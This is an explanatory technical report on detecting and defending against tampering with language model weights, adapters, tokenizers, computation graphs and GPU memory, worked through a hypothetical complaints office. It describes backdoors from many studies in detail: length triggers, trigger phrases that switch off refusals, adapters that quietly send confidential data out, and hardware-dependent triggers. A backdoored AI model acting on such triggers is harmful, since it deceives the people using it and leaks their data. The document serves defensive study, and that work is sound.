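Complaints range from a few lines to many pages, and their length can trigger a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain number of tokens. This trigger needs no unusual word or symbol, so a filter that searches for suspicious content misses it.

In one test, a tampered 4-billion-weight model from Google sorted news articles by topic. The trigger was an exact article length. On articles without the trigger, the model's accuracy was 91.01%, against 91.68% for a clean version. It assigned articles of the trigger length to the attacker's topic 96.88% of the time, while the clean version chose that topic for 25% of the same articles.

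In practice the boundary is blurred. In another test, Wen and colleagues set a threshold of 64 tokens, above which a model was to reveal its system prompt. The model did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in all of them at 67. A plot of errors against length could therefore show a steep rise over a few tokens. Long letters may also be harder to classify for reasons other than tampering, but the errors would then probably increase more gradually.

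Suppose a model with such a backdoor labelled every letter of more than 800 tokens "routine". If 200 of the day's 10,000 letters were that long, and 20 of those were urgent, average accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 points. If all the office's test letters were under 500 tokens, the office would find no errors from the backdoor in testing.

Wen and colleagues suggest testing inputs that have similar meanings but different lengths and looking for abrupt changes. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives the example of comparing a model's behaviour at 500 and 5,000 tokens. The choice of lengths matters, as tests of an existing defence show. The defence mixes extra text into each input, about 60 tokens in the researchers' tests, and checks whether the model's answers become suspiciously uniform. With a threshold of 90 tokens, it worked well on inputs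 of 65 to 70 tokens, which the extra text carried far past the threshold, but gave almost no signal on inputs of 25 to 34.

### Which attacks need access to training

Wen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add examples to someone else's training data but cannot change the finished weights. This is data poisoning rather than weight tampering, so comparing weight files may not reveal it.

| Demonstration | What the attacker has to do | Does the file differ from the developer's release? |
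|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT; Liu and colleagues | Edit finished weights directly | Yes |
| ProjectDiscovery; Paxton-Fear | Train a copy of a finished model further | Yes |
| MetaBackdoor | Add examples to another party's training data | No, if the developer trained on them |

A direct edit made only in GPU memory also leaves the file unchanged. The operator can also train on poisoned examples itself. If the complaints office fine-tuned its model on old letters from a contractor, and some of them were poisoned, it would approve the resulting file, and every later comparison with that file would find a match. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove an existing backdoor. Wen and colleagues took the model that revealed its system prompt and retrained it on news classification, and the trigger still worked about 40% of the time.

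### Finding and reversing an edit from the weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what an investigator can learn from the altered weights alone, without a trustworthy original for comparison. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, usually a strong one, so it may show up among the largest of these matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the largest one pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Meta's newer Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the matrices.

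Removing the largest pieces often removed the edit. For GPT-2 XL, removing 11 of them restored the original next token for 94% of edits. The best restoration rate was 80% for both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 still gave the false answer in about a quarter of cases. Removing a false answer was easier than recovering the true one. For example, one repaired model no longer gave the edited answer about a highway, but it said "Mexico" where the original model had said "Georgia".

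Youssef and colleagues also trained models to work out the inserted answer from an edited matrix, without seeing the question. The models recovered it for 99% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 91% of edits to Qwen2.5. An investigator who recovered the name "Gagarin" this way would still have to find the question it answers, but would have far fewer questions to try. The method needs hundreds of example edits for training, and it starts from a matrix the investigator already believes was edited.

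Detecting whether a model has been edited at all is harder. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 of the largest pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same random passage. Edited versions of GPT-J gave 2.46 on average, compared with 1.37 for unedited ones. For Llama 3 the figures were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. An average difference of this size is a reason to investigate, but an operator cannot tell from it how often the test would flag an unaltered model.

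Removing the largest pieces also destroys legitimate edits, such as updates to outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by shrinking only the parts of those pieces that affect chosen facts. In one test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, this selective method preserved the model's answers for 74% of the edits the researchers wanted to keep, compared with 21% when they removed the pieces entirely. The method requires someone to identify the harmful edits first, and it works best when the model contains only a moderate number of edits.

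Both methods rely on the edit being prominent in the matrix. Some of the changes that Liu and colleagues studied were only around half a percent of the matrix's overall size and may not appear among its largest pieces. Unlike an investigator without an original, the complaints office has an approved file, so it can compare the weights directly and reload the clean ones, however faint the edit and whatever its trigger.

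## Checking model files before they are loaded

The complaints office could compare its server's weight file with the approved one byte by byte, but it would need a second 16-gigabyte copy every time a container started. Comparing hashes avoids the need for that copy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes, so altering even one of the model's 8 billion weights changes the hash. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Its designers intended it to be practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash.

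### From a hash to a signed manifest

To check a model file against a hash, the operator has to know the correct hash. If that hash is stored beside the model in the registry, an intruder who can replace the model can also replace the hash. A digital signature makes this replacement detectable. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered hash.

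A model usually consists of many files, because developers split large sets of weights into pieces called shards and supply configuration and tokenizer files with them. The publisher therefore lists every file and its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing.

Each time the office's server starts, it should:

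1. check the manifest's signature with a public key that the office installed in advance;
2. confirm that the manifest belongs to the model version the office approved;
3. compute the hash of every file it is about to load;
4. compare the results with the manifest, and look for missing or extra files;
5. load the model only if everything matches, and otherwise refuse to start and alert a person.

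The version check stops an intruder from substituting an older release whose signature is still valid. Refusing to start also matters, because a server that only logs a warning will go on mislabelling letters. The office should keep the rejected files, because they are the best evidence of what somebody changed. If the server can read and hash 2 gigabytes per second, the check adds about 8 seconds to each start.

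### A test on a large model

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, built a verifier along these lines and tested it on their own attack, the Pillar Security and Fujitsu experiment mentioned earlier. They attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 176 billion weights. It has a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up according to the words in its input. A small set of other weights, stored in six tensors, controls how these values enter the calculation. The researchers altered only these weights.

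One altered version of the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in a benchmark when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, compared with 0.9% without the phrase. A second version, trained on a different set of requests, complied with 64% when the phrase was present and none when it was absent. On 100 ordinary factual questions, this second version got 84 right and the original model got 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

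The verifier accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and flagged exactly the six altered tensors. Any sound hash check would have rejected the altered file. The more useful lesson is that checking only the memory table would have missed the attack, because every entry in the table was unchanged. Some models let operators store such a table separately, in cheaper storage that more people can write to. The manifest then has to link the table to its model version.

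Fogel and colleagues also hashed each tensor separately in the clean and altered files. The same six tensors differed, and the researchers found none added or missing. Storing a hash for each tensor takes little extra space and lets an investigator see which tensors changed.

A signature check can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. It also fails if an attacker takes over the signing or build system, because the altered model then receives a valid signature. Nor can it detect changes made after the check, for example in GPU memory. Signing therefore reduces the number of people the office has to trust, from everyone who can write to the registry to the few who can sign or build a model.

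### Registries open to strangers

An intruder may not need a password to replace a stored model. *Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes a scan of the public internet by the security company Trend Micro, which found 8,817 container registries that were meant to be private but required no login. The scan probably took place in 2024, because the undated article compares 480 AI-related container images found "this year" with none in 2023.

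Of these, 6,259 (71%) appeared to let anyone upload files. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the registries' replies to different kinds of web request, without uploading anything. Their estimate is plausible, because they also cite an independent researcher who tried to upload harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded with 3,719 (81%).

The scan is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because many of the 1,453 distinct models it found were of other kinds, and the examples in the article recognise faces or inspect traffic. The researchers also did not report finding any altered models. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. According to Oliveira and Fiser, an ONNX file has no built-in check of who made it or whether anyone has changed it, so the operator has to add one.

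### Adapters as a second route

Developers share adapters, often unsigned, through public model sites, container images and cloud storage. In *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), Mike Hepburn of the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack that used a 35-megabyte adapter on a small Qwen model. When a prompt contained confidential drug research, the model tried to send it to an outside address and gave the user an ordinary reply. The adapter responded to the topic rather than a fixed phrase, so searching prompts for a suspicious string would not have found the trigger. The published test shows that the attack can work, but not how reliably, because it has only four prompts. The model leaked data on the two confidential prompts and not on the two harmless ones.

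The base model's files were intact throughout, so their hashes would have matched. A check at start-up can also miss adapters loaded later. The vLLM feature for loading adapters into a running server is off by default, but Red Hat warns that operators sometimes copy the setting that enables it from a development system into production. Anyone who can reach the server's API can then add an adapter without a restart.

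Red Hat advises operators to leave the feature off and load approved adapters when the server starts. It recommends storing these adapters in a private registry and identifying each by its SHA-256 hash rather than a label such as "latest". It also recommends signing every adapter and recording who trained it, from which base model and on what data. Red Hat sells software that enforces such rules, but an operator can follow most of this advice without it. The complaints office uses no adapters, so its manifest should list none and its server should refuse to load any.

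### Tokenizers and computation graphs

A model with untouched weights can still produce wrong labels if somebody alters its tokenizer, which converts each token to a number before the model runs and converts the model's output back into text afterwards. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example from BERT, an older language model, where "deny" is number 9772 and "allow" is 3499. If somebody edits the tokenizer file so that "deny" also becomes 3499, the model processes "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users".

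An edit can also corrupt the answer after the model has computed it correctly, and a check of the weights alone would not find it. At the office, such an edit could print "routine" whenever the model's answer was "urgent". All 400 urgent letters, rather than 40, would then go to the wrong queue, so staff would probably notice sooner.

Tokenizer files are plain text, which makes them easier to edit than weights. Programs often load them from a local cache, and an attacker might redirect a program to a different cache. NVIDIA therefore recommends verifying the files at runtime as well as in storage. It also recommends logging tokens, because the text alone may not reveal that the model received tokens that don't match it.

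The computation graph needs the same protection. It is the set of operations that turns the input and weights into an answer, and formats such as ONNX store it in the model file. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added operations to the graphs of two small language models so that a trigger phrase would switch off their refusals. The modified models complied with 62% and 70% of the harmful test prompts, up from none before the modification, although their original weights were unchanged. Replies took about 1.2% longer, or 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond reply, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

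Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full graph. Hashing the complete ONNX file also covers the graph, but tools that hash only the weight tensors miss changes to it. With other formats, the graph comes from program code, so the manifest has to cover that code. It also has to cover configuration files and the chat template, which wraps standard text around each request.

### Identical files on different hardware

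Two machines with identical model files can behave differently. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security firm CertiK typed "hello Mr Andersen" into OpenAI's Codex. When the model behind it ran on a Mac, the Calculator program opened. When the model ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Codex only replied politely. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 hashes, and nothing in the model's calculation checked which machine it was running on.

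CertiK exploited a difference in how two machines, an A100 and a Mac, handle extremely small numbers. The 16-bit format used for the weights can represent values as small as 2⁻¹³³, but some software rounds the smallest ones to zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, on both machines. The A100 gave the correct result every time, and the Mac gave zero every time. CertiK then trained a model so that this kind of difference determined whether the model requested a command.

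Comparing such a model with the publisher's file would not reveal the backdoor, because it is in the published weights. Testing might not reveal it either if the operator tests on one kind of machine and deploys on another. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. When the office approves a model, it should therefore record the hashes and the hardware and software versions it used for testing.

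### Scanning without a clean original

An operator with no trustworthy original to compare against can search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data, including the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor.

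The scanner gives the model the markers that normally precede a user's message, but no message, and collects its output under 510 combinations of settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples this way, trigger included. The scanner extracts fragments that recur in the output and places each one before some ordinary questions. It then gives each fragment x a score:

L(x) = average over the questions of (γA + δH + ζD)

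- A is the attention that the question's tokens give to the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, a measure of uncertainty. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero.
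- D is based on the log probability of the model's usual answer when the fragment is present. It falls if the fragment pushes the model towards a different answer.

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a lower total is more suspicious. The scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments substantially changes the model's answers. It does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

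The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that Microsoft or others had trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger. It also detected five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

The scanner's main weakness for detecting weight tampering is that it assumes the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. Somebody who edits the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, may leave no such examples for the model to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues also concentrated on fixed triggers, unlike the topic that activated Red Hat's adapter. They offer no formal guarantee of detection. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

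Even a backdoor learned in training may leave little trace in the model's spontaneous output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used short outputs and only one combination of settings, so it covered the idea behind Microsoft's scanner rather than the whole scanner.

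Adapters are small enough to check by examining their weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) does this by measuring, for example, how much of an adapter's effect is concentrated in a few directions, and flagging unusual values. The paper reports 97% accuracy and a false alarm rate under 2% on a collection of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the test had the same four-to-one mix, these figures imply that the method missed more than 7% of the poisoned adapters.

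Poisoned adapters are probably much rarer in practice, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 adapters are poisoned. At a 2% false alarm rate, the method would flag about 200 clean adapters and about nine poisoned ones. The flagged adapters would then need a second, more careful check. CrowdStrike's adapter check also has two stages.

The timing of a scan also matters, because a backdoor can stay inactive until the operator adapts the model to a particular task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on one such backdoor for image models, called BadBone. Before adaptation, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images in one test, the same rate as in a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time. The researchers tried six published defences, and two of them rated every poisoned model as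 clean. The experiment did not involve language models, but it is a good reason to scan the adapted model as well as the downloaded one.

### Comparing a customised model with its base

An operator that has trained a model further can't expect its hash to match the developer's, but can still subtract the original weights from the new ones and look at the pattern of changes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor, Lazarus, that requires changing fewer than 10 neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, but it recommends comparing every new version of a model with its declared base. Ordinary further training changes weights broadly, while an implanted neuron usually involves large changes to a few weight vectors.

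Suppose a layer has 4,096 weight vectors and ordinary training changes each by 1% of its length. An implant changes eight vectors by 100% of their length and leaves the others alone. The average change is then only about 0.2%, smaller than the 1% from training, but the largest change is 100 times as large. An operator should therefore check the largest changes as well as the average.

This pattern suggests tampering but does not prove it. The edit by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, made tiny changes throughout one matrix and might pass for ordinary training. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could identify suspicious changes in weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false alarm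 rates or costs for this method. He added that finding experimental edits does not establish that agents would catch an attacker who designed edits to evade them.

Microsoft considers comparison with the original weights necessary for reliable detection. The office can make later comparisons exact by hashing and signing its customised model as soon as it finishes training and testing. It then needs to judge patterns of change only once, when it compares the developer's release with its own approved version.

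### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise operators to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. Provenance is the record of where a model came from and who has changed it. The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file tested, and the server may load a different one. Recording the tested file's hash lets the operator check that the server loads the same file.

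Under the guidance, operators should record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. The office could still hash the model when downloading it and detect any later change, but it would not know whether somebody had altered the model before the download.

Even a valid signature does not show how the developer trained the model. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted in the same article, point out that developers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data. The signer also may not have trained the original weights. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper published by Cisco, notes that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, and others on Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. NVIDIA's signature on a Qwen-based model would confirm that NVIDIA released the file, but the operator would need another source to learn that the model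 was built on Qwen and might have inherited a fault from it.

Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA expect checks before deployment to reduce problems rather than eliminate them. Even after a model has been verified, they recommend watching for changes to the repositories that distribute it and for newly reported vulnerabilities. Because replacing weights can take time, they also advise keeping controls that operators can update faster, such as access restrictions, output filters and human oversight.

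## Checking weights in GPU memory while the model runs

After the complaints office's server has checked its files and loaded the model, it sorts letters using the copy of the weights in GPU memory, which a file check doesn't cover. Normal operation only reads that copy, so its values should not change while the model runs. An unexplained change justifies an alarm, even if nobody yet knows which answers it affects.

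Some weight changes are legitimate, such as when an operator loads a new version of the model or merges an adapter into the base weights. Loading an adapter separately adds its weights to GPU memory but does not change the base weights. Some serving software can move an idle model's weights out of GPU memory, and systems that train a model while serving it regularly overwrite the weights. If the operator logs all these events, only a change with no matching log entry needs to raise an alarm.

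The approved file's hash is often the wrong reference for this check, because serving software may join matrices, split them between GPUs or convert them to a lower precision as it loads them. The operator can instead load the approved file on a separate, trusted machine with the same software and settings, and hash each tensor there. It should identify tensors by name rather than by memory address, since addresses can differ between servers, and Jain and colleagues' anti-theft software, CloakLM, deliberately scatters weights around GPU memory.

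Hashing the weights on the production server just after it starts would be simpler, but it would miss any change made during loading. The reference hash would come from the altered weights, so every later check would pass.

### An edit by a malicious library

That simpler check would have missed the attack Stealthium demonstrated. The library that Stojaczyk and Tinoco planted made a ROME edit in GPU memory when the program switched the model into the mode for answering questions, before the first answer.

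Security tools on a server usually watch which files processes open, which other processes they start and where they connect on the network. The edit involved none of these. Seen from the host, one Python process was using a GPU, as it would have been without the edit. The only extra activity was a batch of kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU.

Stealthium's sensor links each request to run a kernel to the Python code that made it. On the office's server, those requests should come from the serving software and the libraries it normally uses, so a batch from an unfamiliar library would deserve investigation. Stojaczyk and Tinoco report that the sensor detected the tampering. They say research is ongoing on a second method, which detects the weight change itself and the code responsible. Stealthium sells the sensor and also designed the attack, so the demonstration gives little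 idea of how many edits the sensor would miss on a busy server or how many false alarms it would raise.

Watching kernel requests can also miss tampering. According to Scripps News, an attacker in Eclypsium's scenario with access to a data processing unit, a separate chip that helps run a data centre, can read and modify data in the machine's memory. Such a change need not involve any Python code on the server.

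Malicious libraries do reach AI servers, and Stojaczyk and Tinoco cite two cases from 2026. In March, whenever Python started, a compromised version of LiteLLM, the gateway software mentioned earlier, launched a program that stole credentials. In April, two versions of a package called lightning did much the same when a program imported them. Neither case involved weight tampering, but a library that runs inside the serving program has the access it needs to alter the weights.

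### Flipped bits

Bits in GPU memory can also change without any program writing to them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker needs permission to run programs on the same GPU, which another customer of a shared cloud machine might have, but does not need permission to change the model.

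The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In half precision, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, as in the earlier example. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest bit gives about 0.5005. Many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format with a longer exponent. In that format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

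In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips across four sections of an NVIDIA A6000's memory with error correction off. They showed that one flip in a top exponent bit could cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. On the project's website, they give an example where accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. If the office's model lost that much accuracy, staff would notice almost at once.

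Flipping carefully chosen bits can do narrower damage. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites two attacks that made language models comply with harmful requests by flipping as few as 5 to 25 bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists one of these, PrisonBreak, as a physical attack on GPU memory, and mentions another attack that steers what a model writes about. Many other studies flip bits in software and assume that the attacker can choose any bit. A physical attacker has fewer options, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and each tends to flip in a fixed direction.

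### What error correction detects

The usual defence is error-correcting memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor* that the A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, based on how its memory behaved under attack. This lets the card correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern as a single wrong bit elsewhere in the group, and the card then "corrects" a bit that was right. The check bytes take up 6.25% as much memory as the data, and Lin and colleagues put the slowdown for machine-learning models on an A6000 at up to 10%. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that error correction is commonly off by default on GPUs with the A6000's type of memory.

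With error correction off, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation card, compared with about 16 in the GPUHammer tests. These flips included 387 pairs and two triples that each fell within a single 16-byte group. Lin and colleagues then repeated the test with error correction on, which they could do only on the A6000. The card detected 94 errors it could not correct and wrongly corrected one more. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports two silent miscorrections, but the two triples come from the tests without error correction.

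The 94 detected errors were easy to notice. They occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until somebody reset it. The driver logged each error's location, and within 18 hours the card had flagged itself as eligible for replacement.

The miscorrected error did not cause a crash. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the card treated it as a corrected error. These cards count corrected errors, so the error may leave a trace, although The Next Web writes that it leaves none. One extra corrected error does not prove tampering, since memory also has harmless faults, but a sudden rise in the count is a reason to compare the weights with their reference hashes.

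Bit flips can also give an attacker much wider access to memory. Lin and colleagues used them to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program can reach, which let the program read and write any memory on the GPU, even with error correction on. An attacker with that access could make a targeted edit to the weights. Error correction would not detect the edit, because the card computes a new check byte whenever a program writes a new value. Stealthium's edit would also go undetected for this reason.

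Lin and colleagues also tried the attack on cards with HBM, the type of memory in most data-centre GPUs, and on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000, but found no bit flips on either. A GPU as fast as the office's would normally have HBM.

NVIDIA published guidance on GPUThor in August 2026, which OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computing resources for researchers, summarises in a notice to its members. NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction wherever a card supports it, but not relying on it alone. It also recommends restricting which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach and reviewing who shares each GPU. The guidance lists events to monitor, most of which an ordinary health check would miss: corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets, and remapping, in which the card replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one.

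### Hashing the weights again

The most direct check is to hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals and compare the results with the reference. At 2 gigabytes per second, as before, this takes 8 seconds for the office's model. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes and takes 70 seconds. If the operator spread that work over an hour, one tensor at a time, the hashing program would be busy about 2% of the time. Hashing on the GPU itself could be much faster, because the office's GPU could read 140 gigabytes in 44 milliseconds if its memory could hold that much. However, this would take GPU time away from answering requests.

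Suppose the office checks the weights once an hour and letters arrive evenly. An edit made at a random moment would be in place for half an hour on average before the next check. At 40 misfiled letters a day, about one letter would be misfiled in that time. The office would know when the weights last matched, so it would only need to sort again the 417 or so letters that had arrived since then.

A fixed schedule is less effective against somebody who undoes the edit before each check. An attack as fast as Eclypsium's makes this plausible. The office could instead check at a random moment within each hour. If the altered weights were in place for 10 minutes of every hour, each check would have a one-in-six chance of catching them, and 24 checks together would have about a 99% chance (1 − (5/6)²⁴).

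Comparing a random sample of weights with the trusted copy would take less work than comparing them all, but it reliably detects only tampering that changes many weights. A 1% sample of individual weights would almost certainly include some of the 6,144 that Liu and colleagues' smallest edit changed, but it would have only a 1% chance of including a single weight with a flipped bit. Reliably finding single flips therefore requires checking every weight.

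An intruder with full control of the server could also make it report the old hashes. A hash computed on a suspect machine is therefore only as trustworthy as the software that computes it, which is a reason to isolate that software from the serving program as far as possible.

### Testing the calculation with LM-Fix

LM-Fix gives the model a fixed input and compares the final layer's output, from which the server would choose the next token, with a stored reference. Any difference raises an alarm, even one too small to change the answer. LM-Fix needs no copy or hash of the weights.

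Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten models, flipping one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. Longer test inputs detected more flips but took more time. The table gives their results for a 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the same size as the office's model.

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Extra time per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
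| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

At 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips in each of the ten models. Most of the flips it missed were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. LM-Fix also detected every flip attack in a test of two published methods on a smaller Llama model.

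The percentages for extra time assume a check after every reply, with replies of up to 200 tokens. If the office's GPU takes one second to generate a 200-token reply, a check that adds 4% takes 40 milliseconds, several times as long as generating a one-token label. The office would do better to check periodically. Checking every five minutes would take less than 12 seconds a day.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between checks are safe because Rowhammer is slow. GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per section of memory to produce a useful bit flip. GPUThor has weakened that argument because, with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found a flip suitable for taking over memory in under a minute on each of their four cards.

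The tests of LM-Fix covered only bit flips, so they don't show how well it detects other kinds of tampering. A ROME edit would usually change the output for a test input at least slightly, because the input would usually overlap a little with the edit's subject. But a 200-token input produces at most 200 keys in each layer, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so an edit could lie in many directions that don't affect the test. An operator should therefore keep the test input secret and change it from time to time, so that an attacker can't design an edit to avoid it. The input also tests only the weights it uses, and in a mixture-of-experts model it may not reach some experts.

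LM-Fix treats any difference as a fault, so numerical variation can cause false alarms. The operator should run the test on the same hardware and software each time, and either batch it separately from customers' requests or use the slower routines described earlier.

LM-Fix can also repair corrupted weights. It stores redundant data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size and uses it to recalculate up to 50 corrupted weights per layer. This is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The method works for a few flipped bits but not for a ROME edit, which can change all 16.8 million weights in a matrix. The operator should save a copy of the altered weights as evidence before any repair.

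### Checking every read in hardware

Altered weights can affect some answers between periodic checks. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to prevent this by verifying weights each time the chip reads them from memory. The design works on models whose weights use very few bits, typically 4, and hides the checks inside the weights.

SILK divides 4-bit weights into units of 512. The lowest bit of each weight belongs to a list z of 512 bits, which has to satisfy:

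Hz = c

H is a secret matrix of zeros and ones with 36 rows and 512 columns, and the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The value c is a 36-bit check computed from a secret key, the rest of the unit and the units before it. If the 36 rows of H are independent, 2⁴⁷⁶ lists of 512 bits give c when multiplied by H. The software that prepares the model searches for a list that does little harm to accuracy, and adjusts later weights to compensate. Someone who altered the bits blindly would have about a 1 in 69 billion chance of passing one check.

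A circuit between the memory and the processor verifies these checks as the weights arrive. Each group of 32 units also shares a 128-bit code, and no result leaves the chip until that code matches. In simulations of reading all the weights of a small Qwen model, this design added 0.41% to the read time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design that stores its checks separately. The extra codes take up space equal to 0.2% of the weights' size, and average perplexity rose by less than 0.4%.

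The main obstacle is that the office can't install SILK on its existing GPU, because the circuit has to be part of the chip. Qi and colleagues tested a circuit design rather than a finished chip. They also assume that the approved model is sound and the processor is trustworthy, so SILK is better suited to detecting flipped bits or writes from another device than changes a malicious library makes through the processor.

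### Protecting the cache

GPU memory also contains the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for text it has already processed. The complaints office puts the same system prompt before every letter, so the server can process the prompt once and reuse the results, as vLLM does by default. All the letters then depend on one cached copy, and a flipped bit in that copy can change answers even though every weight is correct.

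In 2,400 trials with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip single bits in such a cache. Flipping the highest exponent bit changed 92% of replies on average, often to obvious nonsense. Flipping the lowest bit still changed 20%, and these replies remained fluent. The corruption affected only requests with the same cached text, and it did not fade over 100 further requests. The replies could be up to 128 tokens long, so the office's one-word labels would probably change less often. Nobody has yet shown a physical attack on a particular block of a shared cache.

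One defence hashes each block of the cache when the server creates the block and again before each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. The method caught all 120 bit flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. A flip that occurs between the check and the calculation can still affect one batch.

The method had no measurable effect on speed, but the test machine handled one request at a time, and its main processor and GPU shared one memory. On an ordinary server, each check would first have to copy the block out of GPU memory. A system prompt of about 100 tokens fills six shared blocks of 2.25 mebibytes each. Hashing them at 2 gigabytes per second takes 7 milliseconds per letter, longer than the 5 milliseconds the office's GPU needs to generate a token. vLLM's developers declined the researchers' patch because they considered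 the attack implausible in current deployments.

Cache hashes don't detect altered weights. If the weights were already wrong when the server created a cache block, the block's hash is valid even though its results are wrong. An operator who restores clean weights without a restart should therefore also clear the cache, which may still contain results from the altered weights.

The table compares the main defences. Costs for hashing refer to the office's model.

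| Defence | What it reads | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Each 16-byte group as the GPU reads it | Extra memory equal to 6.25% of the data; up to 10% slower on an A6000 | Deliberate writes; some errors of three or more bits |
| Periodic hashing | All the weights | 8 seconds of hashing per check | Edits undone before the next check; a falsified result |
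| LM-Fix | The final layer's output for a fixed input | 1% to 7.7% more time if it runs after every reply | Flips in the lowest bits; weights the input does not use |
| SILK | Low-bit weights and cached results as the chip reads them | A new circuit in the chip | A model that was already malicious; changes made through the processor |
| Cache hashes | Cached results for shared text | Copying and hashing each block before reuse | Any change to the weights |

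### What attestation measures

Attestation lets someone elsewhere confirm what hardware and software a machine is running before trusting it. A chip in the machine signs a description of both with a built-in secret key. Whether this protects the weights well enough to replace checks of GPU memory depends on what the description covers and when the chip produces it.

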